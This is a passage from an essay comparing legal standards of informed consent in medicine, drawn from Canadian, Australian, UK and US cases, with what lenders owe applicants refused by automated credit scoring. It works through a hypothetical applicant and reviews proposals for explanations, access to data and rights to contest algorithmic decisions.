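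Three of the nine judges in Arndt's case would have considered only what Arndt herself would have done. Cory replied that the reasonable person, even with so much of the patient included, is still useful because it excludes sincere but irrational beliefs that a doctor could not be expected to anticipate. That role is smaller than the name suggests, but it protects doctors from claims like the one about evil spirits.

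Hindsight is a more serious problem. By the time of a trial, everyone knows that the harm happened, which makes the risk look larger than it did beforehand. The D.C. Circuit worried mainly about hindsight in patients. It thought that a patient's testimony about what she would have chosen was coloured by her injury and "hardly represents more than a guess". It therefore wanted a judge or jury to decide what a prudent person would have done.

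But this replaces the patient's guess with somebody else's, and Robertson found that Canadian judges tended to guess in the doctor's favour. They often reasoned that reasonable patients trust their doctors and follow their advice. Some relied on other doctors' evidence that most of their patients agree to the treatment even after a warning. Robertson considers this inconsistent with *Reibl*, and he seems right. Laskin had refused to let the medical profession decide what patients are told, yet these judges gave the profession's opinion great weight when deciding whether a warning would have mattered. Justice McLachlin's approach in Arndt's case looks better. She would ask what the actual patient would have chosen, and check the answer against the patient's circumstances and attitudes at the time.

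The UK judges also considered the practical objections that appointments are too short to discuss every risk and that the new duty could lead to defensive medicine and more lawsuits. They answered that doctors in other countries had coped, and that patients who accept a known risk may be less likely to sue if it happens. They cited no figures for this, but Robertson's are mildly reassuring. Only 13 of the 117 patients relied solely on a failure to disclose, and he concluded that *Reibl* had done very little to increase the number of claims.

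### Facts about something other than the treatment

Reasonable people care about many things besides medical risks. In another Canadian case from 1980, *Hopp v. Lepp*, a surgeon did not tell his patient that this was his first operation since qualifying as a specialist. Many sensible patients would have wanted to know that, but McGivern and Ivolgina report that the Supreme Court of Canada held that he did not have to disclose it.

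The legal scholar Nadia Sawicki argues in *Modernizing Informed Consent* (2016) that the law's focus on medical facts no longer matches how patients make decisions. She would also require doctors to disclose non-medical information if a reasonable patient would find it material, it lies within the doctor's knowledge and expertise, and disclosing it would not violate public policy. Her proposal would cover a doctor's qualifications, health, and financial conflicts of interest, but not the cost of treatment or its social or legal consequences.

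Without the limit to medical facts, the list of things a patient might reasonably want to know could grow almost indefinitely. Sawicki's requirement of knowledge and expertise is sensible because it keeps doctors from having to give financial or legal advice. But under this rule, a patient who pays for her own care would have no right to hear the price, which may matter more to her than most of the risks.

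Lenders could use a similar limit. Maya's lender knows which figures it used and how they affected the decision. She might well want to know whether another bank would accept her, but her lender has no special knowledge of that.

### One explanation for everyone in Maya's position

A doctor has to imagine what a reasonable patient would want to know, but a lender that refuses thousands of people could find out from the applicants themselves. It could show several possible explanations to a group of applicants in a similar position, such as those with high debts who narrowly missed approval. It could then send everyone in the group the explanation that most of them understood and considered important, with each person's own figures filled in.

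Suppose Maya's lender does this and finds that applicants prefer a clear target to a list of reasons. Her letter says that she would have been approved with a debt-to-income ratio of 36% instead of 45%. This is much more useful than "debt too high for income", because she can work out that, on her present salary, she needs to cut her yearly debt payments from £12,600 to £10,080.

If Maya has no way of saving that £2,520, the target is still significant to her, because she learns how far she is from a loan. The lender would owe her the figure even though it would not change what she does. If the lender left it out and she sued for compensation, she would probably lose for the same reason as Arndt.

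The lender could not replace the reasonable-person test with a fixed number of points, just as a doctor cannot replace it with a fixed percentage. Debt lowered Maya's score by 60 points and missed payments lowered it by 50. With a threshold of 55, the lender would tell her about the debt but not the missed payments, even though removing either would have reversed the decision.

Testing explanations in advance would also reduce the problem of hindsight, since the lender would have evidence from before any dispute began. However, a survey shows what applicants usually want, which may differ from what a reasonable applicant should want. If few applicants consider that their credit records might be wrong, they will favour an explanation that does not mention those records. A judge could decide that a reasonable person would want to hear about two missed payments because records contain mistakes.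 The lender would answer that most people with missed payments on their records presumably did miss them and cannot change the past, and that it had no reason to think Maya was different.

If the judge accepts that answer, the letter about her debts is enough. Maya gets a precise target but loses the clue in the customary letter, which at least mentioned missed payments.

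## The particular-person standard: what matters to this individual

Most refused applicants have no reason to doubt their credit records, but Maya does. Under the particular-person standard, her lender would owe her any information that it knows, or should know, she would find important. Judges in Australia and the UK have added this rule to the reasonable-person standard, so a patient there is entitled to hear what a reasonable person in her position would want to know, plus anything else that she in particular would want to know.

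### A patient with one good eye

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Nearly 40 years later, as she prepared to return to paid work, an eye surgeon named Christopher Rogers told her an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. She had the operation in 1984, but her right eye did not improve, and she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that destroyed the sight in her left eye. This complication follows about one in 14,000 such operations, although an earlier injury like hers makes it slightly more likely.

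Rogers had operated with proper skill, so the lawsuit was about the missing warning. Whitaker had questioned him "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it, and a hospital note recorded her fear that the surgeon would operate on the wrong one. But she never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors thought that only this precise question would have required a warning.

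In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia found that view "curious" and ruled for Whitaker. The court accepted the reasonable-person test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor "is or should reasonably be aware" that this particular patient would care about it. It also noticed an odd consequence of the *Bolam* test, under which medical opinion settles what a doctor must disclose. A patient's question makes no difference, because her wish to know does not change that opinion.

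The trial judge had found that Whitaker's case met only the second half of this test. The High Court suspected that it met the first half too, since anyone with one good eye would worry about losing it. The second half matters more when a patient has a fear most people would not share. In *Rosenberg v Percival* (2001), also in the High Court of Australia, Justice Gummow wrote that even "unreasonable" fears count fully if the doctor knew or should have known about them. Justice Cory's imaginary patient, who believes that a rash is a sign of evil spirits, could therefore claim a warning in Australia if he had told his doctor about the belief.

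In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court adopted the Australian wording as the second half of its test. It added that a patient's expressions of concern are relevant, as well as her specific questions. Nadine Montgomery's repeated worries about her baby's size would have made her case strong under either half.

### What the doctor could have known

A patient can care deeply about something her doctor has no way of discovering. Patricia Percival, a nurse with a doctorate in nursing, had surgery to correct her bite and was left with severe, lasting pain in her jaw joint. One expert estimated the chance of such an outcome at between one in 2,500 and one in 6,000. Percival testified, "If there had been any risk I would not have had the surgery." But she had not asked about her jaw joint beforehand, and Gummow found nothing else that should have alerted the surgeon to a special concern, so the second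 half of the test could not help her even if she had privately had one.

Because the test includes what a doctor should know, a doctor gains no advantage by not listening. Gummow warned judges not to dismiss the second half of the test merely because a patient failed to ask certain questions, since a doctor can learn about a concern in many other ways. A surgeon whose notes record that the patient sings for a living should realise that hoarseness would matter to her, but he could hardly be blamed for not knowing about her career if she had never mentioned it.

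Maya's lender never meets her, but if she writes on the application form that she has never missed a payment, it knows that the two records of missed payments would surprise her. It might also have reason to be suspicious if the missed payments came from an account at an address she had never given. Otherwise it can say that it had no way of knowing, so the safest form for the lender is one that gives applicants no room to write anything.

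Judges could close this gap by requiring the lender to ask. The UK Supreme Court moved towards such a duty when it described a doctor's advice as a dialogue and said that "bombarding" patients with technical information is not enough. But it described the aim of the dialogue as making sure that the patient understands her condition and options, which is different from finding out what she values.

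### Whose choice decides the lawsuit

Norma Jo Scott had a hysterectomy because of fibroid tumours in her womb. Afterwards urine leaked through an opening between her bladder and vagina, and she needed three more operations to repair it. She said she would have refused the hysterectomy if her surgeon had told her about the risks and alternatives. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma made informed consent part of the state's law when it decided her case, *Scott v. Bradford* (1979).

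All nine judges agreed that doctors must disclose material risks, but they split five to four over causation. The minority wanted to follow the D.C. Circuit and consider what a reasonable patient would have chosen, while the majority considered what the actual patient would have chosen. Under the minority's rule, a patient who would have refused an operation that most people accept would lose her lawsuit, even though the doctor's silence had taken away the decision that the duty was meant to protect. Scott still lost, because the new duty applied only to later cases and the majority saw no fault in the instructions to her jury. The court was still building on her case 36 years later, in *Allen v Harrison* (2016).

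The obvious objection is that patients testify with hindsight. Justice McHugh observed in Percival's case that most patients who sue over an injury sincerely believe they would have refused if warned. The Oklahoma judges said that a careful doctor can protect himself by informing every patient adequately, so that causation never comes up. That only partly answers the objection, because the doctor has to decide beforehand which risks are material, and a court may disagree years later.

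Evidence from before the injury is a better safeguard. Whitaker's questions and the hospital note showed how much she feared for her good eye, and by the time her case reached the High Court, nobody seriously disputed that a warning would have stopped her. Percival had no such evidence, so her lawyer had to recall her to the witness box to say what she would have chosen, after the experts had testified about how rare her injury was. The trial judge gave her answer no weight, and the High Court let his finding stand.

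New South Wales has turned this suspicion of hindsight into a rule. Under the state's *Civil Liability Act 2002*, judges must decide what the injured person herself would have done, but they may not consider anything she said about it after the injury unless it counts against her. This keeps the test focused on the patient's own choice while excluding the least reliable evidence of it. But the rule seems too strict, because judges can already discount a self-serving answer, and a patient who kept her worries to herself may have no other evidence.

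Considering the actual patient also brings in choices other than accepting or refusing treatment. Gummow recounts an earlier Australian case, *Chappel v Hart* (1998), in which the patient would have needed the same operation eventually. If she had been warned, she would have waited and looked for the most experienced surgeon available. She won because the rare injury would very probably not have happened if she had had the operation then.

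### The case for starting from the individual

A rule based on the ordinary person is least reliable for people whose lives or values are unusual, yet they have as much right to decide as anyone else. In *Sidaway*, as the UK Supreme Court recalled, Lord Templeman accepted that a patient may even make an "unbalanced and irrational judgment" about her treatment. If she may decide for reasons that others would reject, it is hard to see why a doctor who knows those reasons should be free to ignore them when choosing what to tell her. Using that knowledge often takes little effort. Rogers only had to respond to a fear that Whitaker kept expressing, not investigate her life.

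Arvind and McMahon go further and argue that the law should start from what patients need from healthcare. The surveys they cite suggest that these needs vary a lot. For example, taking part in decisions matters much more to patients over 65 than to those under 35. Many patients care more about respect and having their problems taken seriously than about having a say in their treatment. People who are frightened or in pain often struggle to take in information.

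Arvind and McMahon therefore criticise *Montgomery* for treating the patient too much like a customer, who gets the facts from the doctor, chooses alone and lives with the result. They would replace the duty to disclose material risks with a broader duty to help patients take part in the decision. A doctor would have to explore the patient's values and goals, work out which are relevant to the treatment, and advise her on how well each option fits them. Hospitals would have their own duty to provide the time, training and facilities for this. *Missing the point*, a critique of *Rogers*, likewise credits the judges with recognising the values of particular patients but objects to their emphasis on disclosure.

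This is a strong argument against giving someone a list of facts and leaving her to decide alone, but it is harder to turn into a rule for lawsuits. Hall explains that the draft US restatement does not require shared decisions, partly because courts have difficulty establishing what happened between a doctor and a patient. A US presidential commission on medical ethics had similar doubts in 1982 and feared that a legal requirement could do harm. The draft instead requires doctors to make a reasonable effort to convey the information, taking into account factors such as how well the patient understands English. Hall's point is persuasive for individual doctors but weaker against a duty on hospitals, because a court can check the length of appointments without reconstructing a conversation.

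Only part of the proposal fits a loan refusal, because Maya and her lender do not decide together whether she gets the money. She still has to decide what to do next, and a lender that took her needs seriously would help her see whether to dispute the records, pay down her debts or apply elsewhere.

### People who do not ask

The standard entitles people who speak up to more information. Two patients may be equally afraid of the same remote risk, but if only one mentions it, the doctor owes only her the extra warning. The UK Supreme Court had criticised the older law for this kind of inequality. Keeping the reasonable-person test as the first half of the rule reduces the inequality, because the doctor must still tell the silent patient whatever an ordinary person would want to know.

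The need to prove causation can widen the gap. Arvind and McMahon point out that Nadine Montgomery was not a typical patient. She had a background in molecular biology, she worked for a pharmaceutical company, and her mother and sister were doctors. They compare her with the patient in *Britten v Tayside Health Board* (2016). Nobody had warned him that his treatment might cause a relapse of his bipolar disorder, a risk that other treatments would have avoided. He lost because the court thought he would probably have followed his doctor's recommendation anyway, even though his trust in his doctor made an honest warning more important.

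He might not have won under the reasonable-person test either. Robertson found Canadian judges reasoning that reasonable patients follow their doctors' advice, which leads to the same result. Both standards have this problem because they make compensation depend on whether the final choice would have been different.

Finding out what matters to each person also takes time. Doctors surveyed for the General Medical Council complained that they had too little time with patients and too little training in this kind of conversation. A lender that refuses thousands of applicants a month would find it even harder to have someone talk to each one.

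### What the same fact is worth to two applicants

Suppose another applicant, Daniel, has the same figures as Maya and also scores 424. He remembers being ill and forgetting some bills, so he puts the chance that both missed-payment records are errors at only 2%, while Maya puts it at 60%. Disputing the records costs £50 in time and fees, and the loan is worth £1,000 to each of them.

Assume that a dispute removes any record that is wrong and leaves any record that is right. It then pays off only if both records are errors, because an applicant with one missed payment left would score 449 and still fail. If p is the chance that both are errors, the average gain from a dispute is:

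p × £1,000 − £50

| | Maya | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both records are errors | 60% | 2% |
| Average benefit | £600 | £20 |
| Cost of the dispute | £50 | £50 |
| **Average gain or loss** | **+£550** | **−£30** |

A dispute is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance above 5%. Maya should therefore dispute the records, and Daniel should leave them alone.

Economists use the term *value of information* for how much a fact improves someone's decision. Neither applicant can dispute records they don't know about, so without the fact both gain nothing. Once the lender tells them, Maya can expect to gain £550. Daniel loses nothing, since he can decide not to dispute, but the fact is worth £0 to him as a guide to action.

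The calculation is narrower than the legal test, because Daniel may want to know why the lender refused him even if he does nothing about it. The figures also depend on what each applicant believes. If Maya is overconfident and the true chance is 2%, telling her will lead her into a dispute that loses her £30 on average, and respecting her judgment includes accepting that risk.

The two applicants look the same in the lender's data because they differ only in what they remember. Suppose one in 20 applicants with these figures is like Maya and the rest are like Daniel. Knowing about the records is then worth an average of £27.50 per applicant. If the lender had to interview everyone, at £30 each, to find the applicants like Maya, the interviews would cost more than the applicants gained.

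### A system that can ask

An automated conversation could cost far less than an interview. If it cost 50p per applicant, cost would largely stop being an objection in this example. The lender could also ask every applicant the same opening questions, so that they would not need the confidence to start the conversation themselves.

Maya cannot say that the missed payments matter to her until she knows that the lender counted them. A chatbot that began with "What would you like to know?" would repeat the old mistake of relying on the patient's questions. It would do better to show her the four factors and her figures first, and then ask whether any of them looks wrong or surprising. When she points to the missed payments, it could rerun the scorecard without them and tell her that she would have passed, but that correcting only one record would not be enough. Daniel, who recognises both missed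 payments, might ask about his debts instead and learn that a ratio of 36% would be enough.

This would help only if the chatbot's figures came from the scorecard itself, since a fluent answer can still be false. A lender would also have to let applicants talk to a person, because some applicants write poorly or dislike explaining themselves to a machine.

A written record of the conversation would make the legal standard easier to apply. It would show what the lender knew about Maya's concerns and when, much as the hospital note did for Whitaker. If the lender then left the missed payments out of its final explanation, it could not claim not to have known that they mattered to her. The record would also date from before any lawsuit, so it would not be affected by hindsight.

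But a lender that knows what matters to Maya can also use that knowledge against her. Suppose she mentions that she needs a car by Monday to start a new job. Without saying anything false, the chatbot could dwell on her debts, pass quickly over the missed payments and offer her a more expensive loan that she can have today. Arvind and McMahon cite a survey in which medical practitioners acknowledged regularly guiding patients towards particular outcomes. Those practitioners had a duty to look after the patient, whereas a lender may profit from the choice it encourages.

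Arvind and McMahon also draw on a distinction between a decision that reflects a person's own values and one that nobody else has induced her to make. A personalised explanation can help someone reach a decision that reflects her values while also inducing her to make it. The expensive loan reflects Maya's wish to start work on Monday, but she might not have taken it if the lender had explained clearly that she could challenge the refusal. One precaution would be to keep sales offers out of the conversation.

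The conversation would also collect personal information that the scorecard never needed. To explain why she doubts the records, Maya might have to describe a divorce, an illness or a stolen identity. If she fears that the lender will use this in its next decision about her, she may stay silent, and the lender won't learn what she needs. A ban on using her answers for scoring or marketing would help. Deleting them quickly would also protect her privacy, but it would destroy her evidence of what the lender knew, so she should at least get a copy first.

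A missed payment is important and can be described briefly, so there is no need to ask applicants whether they want to know about it. The lender could list both payments, with their dates and accounts, in every refusal letter and say whether removing them would have changed the result. Daniel could easily skip those lines, and Maya would learn what she needed without telling the lender anything about her life. Asking is more useful when a model uses hundreds of inputs, too many to cover in a letter.

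## The case for owing grounds for a challenge instead of consent-style disclosure

Whitaker could have declined the operation that cost her the sight of her good eye, and Montgomery could have asked for a caesarean. All three disclosure standards measure information by its importance to a choice like theirs. Maya has no such choice, because the decision is the lender's and the lender has already refused her. Under a different rule, she would get whatever she needs to show that the refusal was a mistake.

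This objection to the medical model has limits, since Maya still has to decide what to do next and a disclosure standard can cover facts that matter to that choice. But a duty to tell her something does not include a duty to act on her reply. A surgeon who has explained a risk can stop there, because the patient can protect herself by refusing. If Maya's lender lists the missed payments and then ignores her proof that they are errors, it has met all three standards and she still has no loan. The causation test doesn't suit her case either, because a court asks what a properly informed patient would have chosen, and Maya wanted the loan all along.

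The explanation owed depends on who makes the decision, whether it concerns medicine or money. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation is in much the same position as Maya, while a borrower comparing two loan offers is more like a patient choosing between treatments.

### Kim and Routledge's argument from consent

Maya did agree to let the lender use her data when she applied. Kim and Routledge (2021) argue in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that such agreements already entitle people to an explanation after the decision.

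In their analysis, consent has four parts: the person who agrees, the person allowed to act, the act, and some explanation of what the act involves. A patient lets a surgeon operate after hearing about the operation, and Maya let the lender score her after seeing its terms. A poor explanation makes the consent poor too.

Their first premise is that consent to algorithmic decisions is incomplete without assurance that the company deserves trust. A company whose system learns from data cannot say beforehand exactly what information it will use, what it will infer or what mistakes it will make, so the applicant has to rely on the company in matters neither can predict. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they compare a request for consent to a promise, because the request invites trust and makes the company answerable for that trust.

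The second premise is that a company's willingness to explain itself afterwards is uniquely helpful evidence that it deserves this trust. Kim and Routledge distinguish two explanations that a company owes. It owes a "remedial" explanation to anyone it has harmed or wronged. In 2019, for example, a man received an Apple Card credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, which left her unable to tell what the company should correct. A company owes an "updating" explanation to anyone whose data it uses, harmed or not, because people should adjust their trust as they get new evidence. The medical parallel is tissue removed during surgery. Nobody can foresee all the research that might use it, so the patient should be able to veto later uses.

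If both premises hold, a right to an explanation after the decision helps complete the original consent. The updating explanation is the more useful of the two for Maya, who does not yet know whether the lender has wronged her. But her case suggests that people also need explanations for another reason. Her scorecard is simple and fixed, so the lender could have made the scoring fully predictable by printing the scorecard on the application form. She would still need an explanation afterwards, because the scorecard would not show what was on her credit record.

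The second premise is also too strong. Maya could have other reasons to trust the lender, such as a guarantee of compensation or an independent ombudsman. Kim and Routledge reply that people need an explanation to know what a company should put right. This is a good answer about compensation, but an ombudsman could receive the explanation in Maya's place.

They also address the objection that companies do not owe customers what doctors owe patients. They argue that a firm becomes a trustee when people entrust it with their data, much as directors act for shareholders, and that medicine took decades to develop its own public ethics. The comparison with directors is optimistic, since shareholders can vote directors out but customers cannot vote out a firm. They also concede a more damaging point, that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where a company does not need consent.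 A lender that could check Maya's record without asking her would then owe her less of an explanation, even though she had less control.

### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation that does not depend on Maya's consent. According to Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to find their way through society's rules to reach their goals, and to challenge decisions that go against them. They can do neither well without knowing how an institution applied its rules to them.

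Huang and Grote take up one of her examples, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and scored badly on personality tests when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. A discrimination lawsuit followed, on the ground that the tests were irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his performance. To argue his case, he needed both these reports and the employers' knowledge of how the tests counted in their hiring decisions.

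Some critics object that the right would hold algorithms to a higher standard than other decision-makers, and some philosophers doubt that self-advocacy is enough on its own to establish a right. Another objection is that ordinary people lack the statistical knowledge to use what they learn, though Vredenburgh suggests that case workers could help. This objection has little force in Maya's case, since she only has to recognise bills she paid, but it is much more serious for someone who must show that a complex model misjudged her.

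### Wrong by the lender's own standards

A person who wants to challenge a decision needs some idea of what would make it wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse, which takes the decision to be correct, from contestation, which starts from the possibility that it is mistaken.

Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. A *normatively correct* decision matches the truth: the lender approves her if y = 1 and refuses her if y = 0. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender has to estimate it from her features x, such as income and debts, and choose a threshold τ for how likely repayment must be. An *epistemically correct* decision is the one her true features warrant:

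d(x) = 1 if P(y = 1 | x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The actual decision relies on the model's estimate of that probability, p̂, and on the features in the lender's files, x̃:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%. If it refuses ten people who each have a 70% chance, all ten decisions are correct given the evidence, yet about seven of them would have repaid. The lender accepted mistakes of this kind when it set the threshold, but not mistakes that come from a bad estimate or a false record.

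Both definitions assess the decision against the lender's own aims. This is useful in a negotiation, because a lender that wants reliable borrowers should want to correct such errors. But it doesn't help an applicant who thinks the aims or the threshold are unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also challenge decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those challenges aside.

### Why an odd explanation is not proof

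A strange explanation does not necessarily show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on records of 1,000 borrowers in Germany and looked at one applicant it had refused. The model would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 1,382 instead of 1,344, although most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get.

LIME, a method that approximates a complex model around one person with a simple weighted sum, also gave the requested amount a positive weight for the same applicant, so the model did seem to favour larger loans. Something is wrong with the model for applicants like this one, but the refusal may still be right.

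An example adapted from one of theirs shows why. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a chance of repayment above 50%, but its model estimates twice the true chance for risky applicants. Ann's true chance is 20%, so the model estimates 40% and the lender refuses her. Ben's true chance is 26%, so the model estimates 52% and the lender approves him. Ann can fairly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently, but its mistake was approving Ben, whose true chance is also below 50%.

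The same problem affects Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions that are nearly always enough to settle the model's decision about similar people. In a second model, a low value for current-account status and a loan term of more than 31 months led to refusal every time. This clashed with the rule of thumb that applicants with long loans and good savings should succeed. Some applicants met both sets of conditions, so if the rule of thumb is correct, the model must be wrong about some of them, but not necessarily about the person who received the explanation.

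These results assume that the person's intuition is correct, but it may be wrong, and LIME can describe a model inaccurately. The model in the German example was also poor. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%. A better model should produce fewer such oddities, but those that remain would be no stronger as proof.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

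Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: conflicting models, wrong inputs and neglected facts.

Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about one person because developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

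That figure doesn't show how likely it is that her refusal was a mistake, which is what she needs to know. It is a minimum for mistakes in either direction, and the 30 models that approved her could be the ones in error. A split of 70 to 30 is a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision without that review.

The case for owing grounds for a challenge is more direct when the inputs are wrong. A loan applicant often cannot see such errors because she knows only what she entered, not what the lender found elsewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues propose showing her the recorded data and letting her query the model with a limited set of other values, which they call "what-if" access. If she proves that her true values are different and the model returns an approval for them, the lender should reverse the refusal, because it could object only by doubting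 the model it used to refuse her.

Sometimes every input is correct but the model leaves out an important fact. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts, notes or a version history that the detection software never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But real models are not ideal, and a lender rarely has a model that includes the new fact a loan applicant raises, so the applicant has to explain why it should change the outcome.

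This third kind of evidence could help Daniel, whose missed payments are real. The scorecard doesn't account for illness. If he can show that he was seriously ill when he missed the payments and has paid on time since recovering, he can argue that losing 50 points exaggerates the risk of lending to him.

Lenders would have to pay for extra models and for staff to consider new evidence, and they might reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law arguably already gives people rights to this evidence, and they reply that a company unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. Their reply is reasonable for showing applicants their data, which costs little, but training many models to check one small loan is harder to justify.

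### Enough for a review or enough to win

Huang and Grote require less than Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask what would justify reversing a decision. For Huang and Grote, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. The German applicant's odd counterfactual might justify a review even though it could not justify a reversal, so the two papers disagree less on this point than they seem to.

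Huang and Grote are still pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, mainly because so many can be true at once. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have succeeded with another year of experience, but also if he had been white. The extra year may be the "smallest" change, but only the counterfactual about race helps him challenge the decision. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send can easily leave out the one about race.

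Even an honest employer would have many combinations of characteristics to check. A candidate might have succeeded as a white man even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With five such characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test.

Other counterfactuals help only people with specialist knowledge. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the link between veganism and fatigue probably does not apply to him. He can make that argument only if he understands how both his diet and his disease affect his iron levels.

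Mistakes in the data have a simpler remedy. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for an applicant, a counterfactual will expose the mistake only if it happens to mention that ratio. Huang and Grote would have the bank show applicants its records and ask whether the records are correct. For the harder cases, they propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to look for. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model.

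### What happened in 168 cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, the independent researcher Stewart (2026) looked for evidence that access to data matters more than explanations. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. A case counted as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the person affected, a court order or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

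| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| **Full or partial** | **101** | **8** | **31** | **93%** |
| **None** | **1** | **10** | **17** | **9%** |

The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. Among people with access to evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether they received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed. The only success without access came in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts from benefits after a public outcry.

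The gap between 9% and 93% is probably larger than the effect of access. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and does not claim that access caused the successes.

The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a case could be coded as having access partly because it was strong. At least three of the cases without access, all disputes over Uber and Lyft drivers, failed because of arbitration agreements, and more data about the algorithm would not have changed that. Stewart also coded every case alone. A second look at 50 of them two weeks later gave the same answer on access for 47, but this does not show that another person would have agreed. One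 table also counts 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11.

All six cases that failed despite full access involved online platforms, which a US law known as Section 230 shields from liability for what users post. Even with good evidence, people cannot win a case if the law does not recognise their complaint.

Stewart's best argument is that a case ought to fail because the evidence is against it, not because the person couldn't get any. That principle supports giving Maya her payment records even if most applicants who check theirs find nothing wrong.

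### A right to rerun the system

Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation", which would let people test the system without going to court. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. The company would have to run them on the same version of the model that made the decision. She would see the resulting scores but not the code. If the company had not kept that version, the presumption would be in her favour.

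In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 in an employer's screening, where the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Crossing the pass mark gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer must then justify the difference. A large enough change in her ranking would also give her grounds, even if her score stayed below the pass mark.

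Unlike in an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the applicant chooses what to vary, so a lender could no longer hide Maya's missed payments by leaving them out of its search. Many people would struggle to design useful tests, so Stewart also proposes that companies run a standard set automatically and that public services help with harder cases.

Companies may fear that applicants will use the tests to game the model. Stewart replies that 50 tests are far too few to map a system with dozens of inputs. But those tests would probably be enough to work out Maya's entire scorecard, so a lender with a simple model would have to give up some secrecy. Companies could also cheat by making the system behave better during tests than in real decisions. Stewart compares this to emissions-testing fraud and suggests unannounced audits.

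Maria's kind of test works for details that ought to make no difference, such as a name or a choice of words, whereas missed payments ought to count. If Daniel reran the scorecard without his missed payments, he would get 474, as Maya would, but he would have no grounds for an appeal because his records are accurate. A rerun can show that a disputed fact decided the outcome, but an applicant needs separate evidence that the fact is false.

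### Górski's case for justification

A rerun also does not show why a fact should count at all. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that lenders owe consumers a justification, and that technical explanations such as lists of weights mostly serve the people who build the models. He cites research in which even lawyers struggled to understand such explanations.

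Górski distinguishes between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts and the relevant law and show how they lead to her ruling, but nobody expects her to describe what went on in her mind during the hearing. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply say that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision simply by pointing to a credit score. The bank's justification should state the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and connect them in a logical argument.

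This would give Maya something specific to dispute. Her lender might write that it requires 460 points, that its records show two missed payments, and that it deducts 25 points for each because people who have missed payments are more likely to default. Maya could accept that rule but deny that she missed the payments. Daniel could admit that he missed his and argue that the rule should not apply to someone who was ill.

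A lender could write a respectable justification that has little to do with how the model produced the score. In court, the parties know what evidence the judge had and can appeal the judge's reasons. Without the recorded data and a way to rerun the model, an applicant has no similar check on a lender's reasons. Górski's proposal therefore works better as an addition to Stewart's than as an alternative.

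### What Maya could prove

If the lender owes Maya grounds for a challenge, it must show her both payment records, with the dates and accounts, and let her rerun the scorecard without those records. The rerun gives 474, 14 points more than she needs. She can then collect bank statements or other proof that she paid. If the proof is good, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own rules, and the lender should approve the loan.

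A rerun with only one record removed would show her that she must disprove both. But even a challenge that fails to reverse the decision can make recourse much easier. If she disproves only one record, she is 11 points short instead of 36, and a debt-to-income ratio of 42.25% would be enough. She would then have to cut her yearly debt payments by £770 instead of £2,520.

Daniel gets less from this rule. The lender does not have to tell him that a ratio of 36% would be enough, because that figure is advice and not evidence of a mistake. But if he has the same right to rerun the scorecard, he can find the figure himself by entering lower debts.

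## Whether patients must be told that an AI advised their doctor

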